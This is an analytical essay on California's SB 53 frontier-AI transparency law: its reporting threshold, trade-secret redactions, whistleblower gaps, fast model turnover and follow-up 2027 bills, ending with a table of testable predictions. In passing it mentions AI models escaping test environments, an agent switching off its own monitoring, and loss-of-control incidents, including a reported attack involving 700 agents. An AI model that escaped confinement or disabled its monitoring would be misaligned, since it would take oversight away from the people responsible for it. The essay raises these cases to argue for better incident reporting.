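Welfare offices make thousands of decisions a year, so someone could in principle count how many were wrong, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a law prevented. Even a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the law had worked. Suppose the law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which would be a huge success. The chance of getting through ten years without one rises from about 82% (0.98¹⁰) to about 90% (0.99¹⁰), so a quiet decade is likely either way.

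Researchers will have to study near misses, just as they studied safety citations as well as injuries at mines. That is a good reason to think SB 53's reporting threshold is too high, since requiring reports only after someone is hurt will produce very little data on the events that could warn of something worse.

Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention with frontier AI. The Dutch government could repay students €2,000 plus interest years later, but a payment like that would do little for the victims of an engineered epidemic.

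#### Better reasons for secrecy

An AI company that publishes exactly how its model escaped from a test environment could help somebody attack a hospital. That risk is a much stronger argument for secrecy than the risk of benefit cheats gaming SyRI, and it justifies reporting some kinds of information confidentially to a competent regulator.

Public safety does not justify everything that AI developers want to keep private. They also claim trade secrecy, as Northpointe did for COMPAS. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case is on appeal, and Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, expects the outcome to affect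 transparency rules well beyond California. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets, so readers will not know whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

#### Staff who could speak up

Much of the evidence on older systems came from outsiders who spent months asking for documents. An AI company employs hundreds of people who understand the risks and could tell a regulator that a report is misleading. Even one credible warning could expose a careful omission, so these employees could matter more than the published reports.

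SB 53 protects some of these people from retaliation, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The statute's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and sees an agent switch off its own monitoring may not qualify. This is a strange gap, because employees outside those safety roles may be the most likely to notice a hidden problem.

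#### Models that change every few months

Officials used the points system for Dutch student grants for eleven years, while a frontier developer may replace its main model several times a year. If an audit takes five months and the company releases a new model every four months, each audit will describe a model that already has a successor. Rules about incidents, staff and monitoring will stay useful longer than a report on one model's test scores.

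Replacing models quickly also makes faults easier to fix, because an AI company can correct them in its next release, much as IBM did with its face-analysis software.

### Is transparency a good place to start?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom convened, proposed the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. Companies decide how to manage their risks and disclose what they are doing, and the government checks. *Trust but Verify* defends this as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who write detailed rules now may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait until they understand the risks, the harm may come first. Disclosure lets them collect evidence before they decide on detailed rules.

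The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Amsterdam's failed attempt to remove bias from Smart Check gives this view some support, because a law requiring every Dutch city to make the same adjustment would have spread the mistake.

Critics answer that California chose the weaker law under pressure. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho that settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

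The Hugging Face hack is the critics' best example. SB 53 was meant to gather evidence, but it missed the most important piece in its first year. Officials and the public learned about the hack from OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's statement and the attorney general's investigation, all of which could have happened without the law. Defenders can fairly reply that the remedy is a lower reporting threshold, and that one omission in a new law's first year does not discredit the whole approach.

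A harder problem for the transparency-first approach is that nothing in SB 53 triggers stricter rules, however many incidents occur. Evidence can pile up for years if nobody has to act on it. In the Netherlands, repeated pressure from parliament has still not produced a legal duty to register algorithms.

California has moved faster than that. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that Bonta and state senator Josh Becker presented new AI bills on 7 December 2026, just over a year after Newsom signed SB 53. Becker's bill would add transparency duties and limit some uses of computing power. Lawmakers also want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB* (2026), which reviews AB 1 and Becker's bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed AB 1 for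 bringing SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place".

OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to go beyond that law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who suspected that the company also wanted to put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Both motives are plausible, and the proposal would close a gap in the law either way.

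Transparency's supporters hoped that evidence would come first and stronger rules would soon follow. That may be happening, but the evidence came mainly from a highly visible accident and a subpoena. Starting with disclosure was defensible in 2025, but stopping there would be a poor choice, especially now that the state knows its reporting rule can miss an attack by 700 agents.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

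| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few incidents appear in official counts | 85% | Lawsuits, journalists and company posts reveal more loss-of-control incidents than the official state totals contain | The official totals are at least as large as the number that emerges elsewhere |
| Published reports omit important results | 80% | Courts, regulators or auditors show that at least two developers left a serious known problem out of a published report | Outsiders with access to internal records check at least three developers and find no such omission |
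| The public rarely reads the documents | 95% | In a representative survey, fewer than 5% of AI users have opened a safety framework or model report | 5% or more have done so |
| Regulators, litigants and specialists use them | 85% | A regulator or plaintiff relies on a published safety document in a case against a developer other than OpenAI | Nobody does |
| Disclosure alone does not end risky practices | 65% | A developer discloses that a model failed its own safety test, then keeps using it or releases a close successor without an outside check | Every developer that discloses such a failure stops until an outsider has checked the repair |

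California's yearly incident summary will be the most useful new source, and New York's oversight office should add its own reports. According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the White House task force had 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

If a company reports more incidents than it did the year before, its models may have become more dangerous, or it may have become more honest. Regulators could tell these apart by asking how many agents the company ran and how closely it monitored them. If it reported 5 incidents from 1,000 monitored test runs in 2026 and 40 from 20,000 in 2027, the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%.

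The prediction about omissions may be impossible to test. If no court, regulator or independent auditor sees the companies' internal records, outsiders won't be able to tell which developers left things out. Congress could also disrupt several of these tests. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive federal AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had not passed by mid-November. If a federal law overrode the state laws before they had been in force for long, Europe would become the main place to test whether mandatory disclosure changes what frontier developers do.
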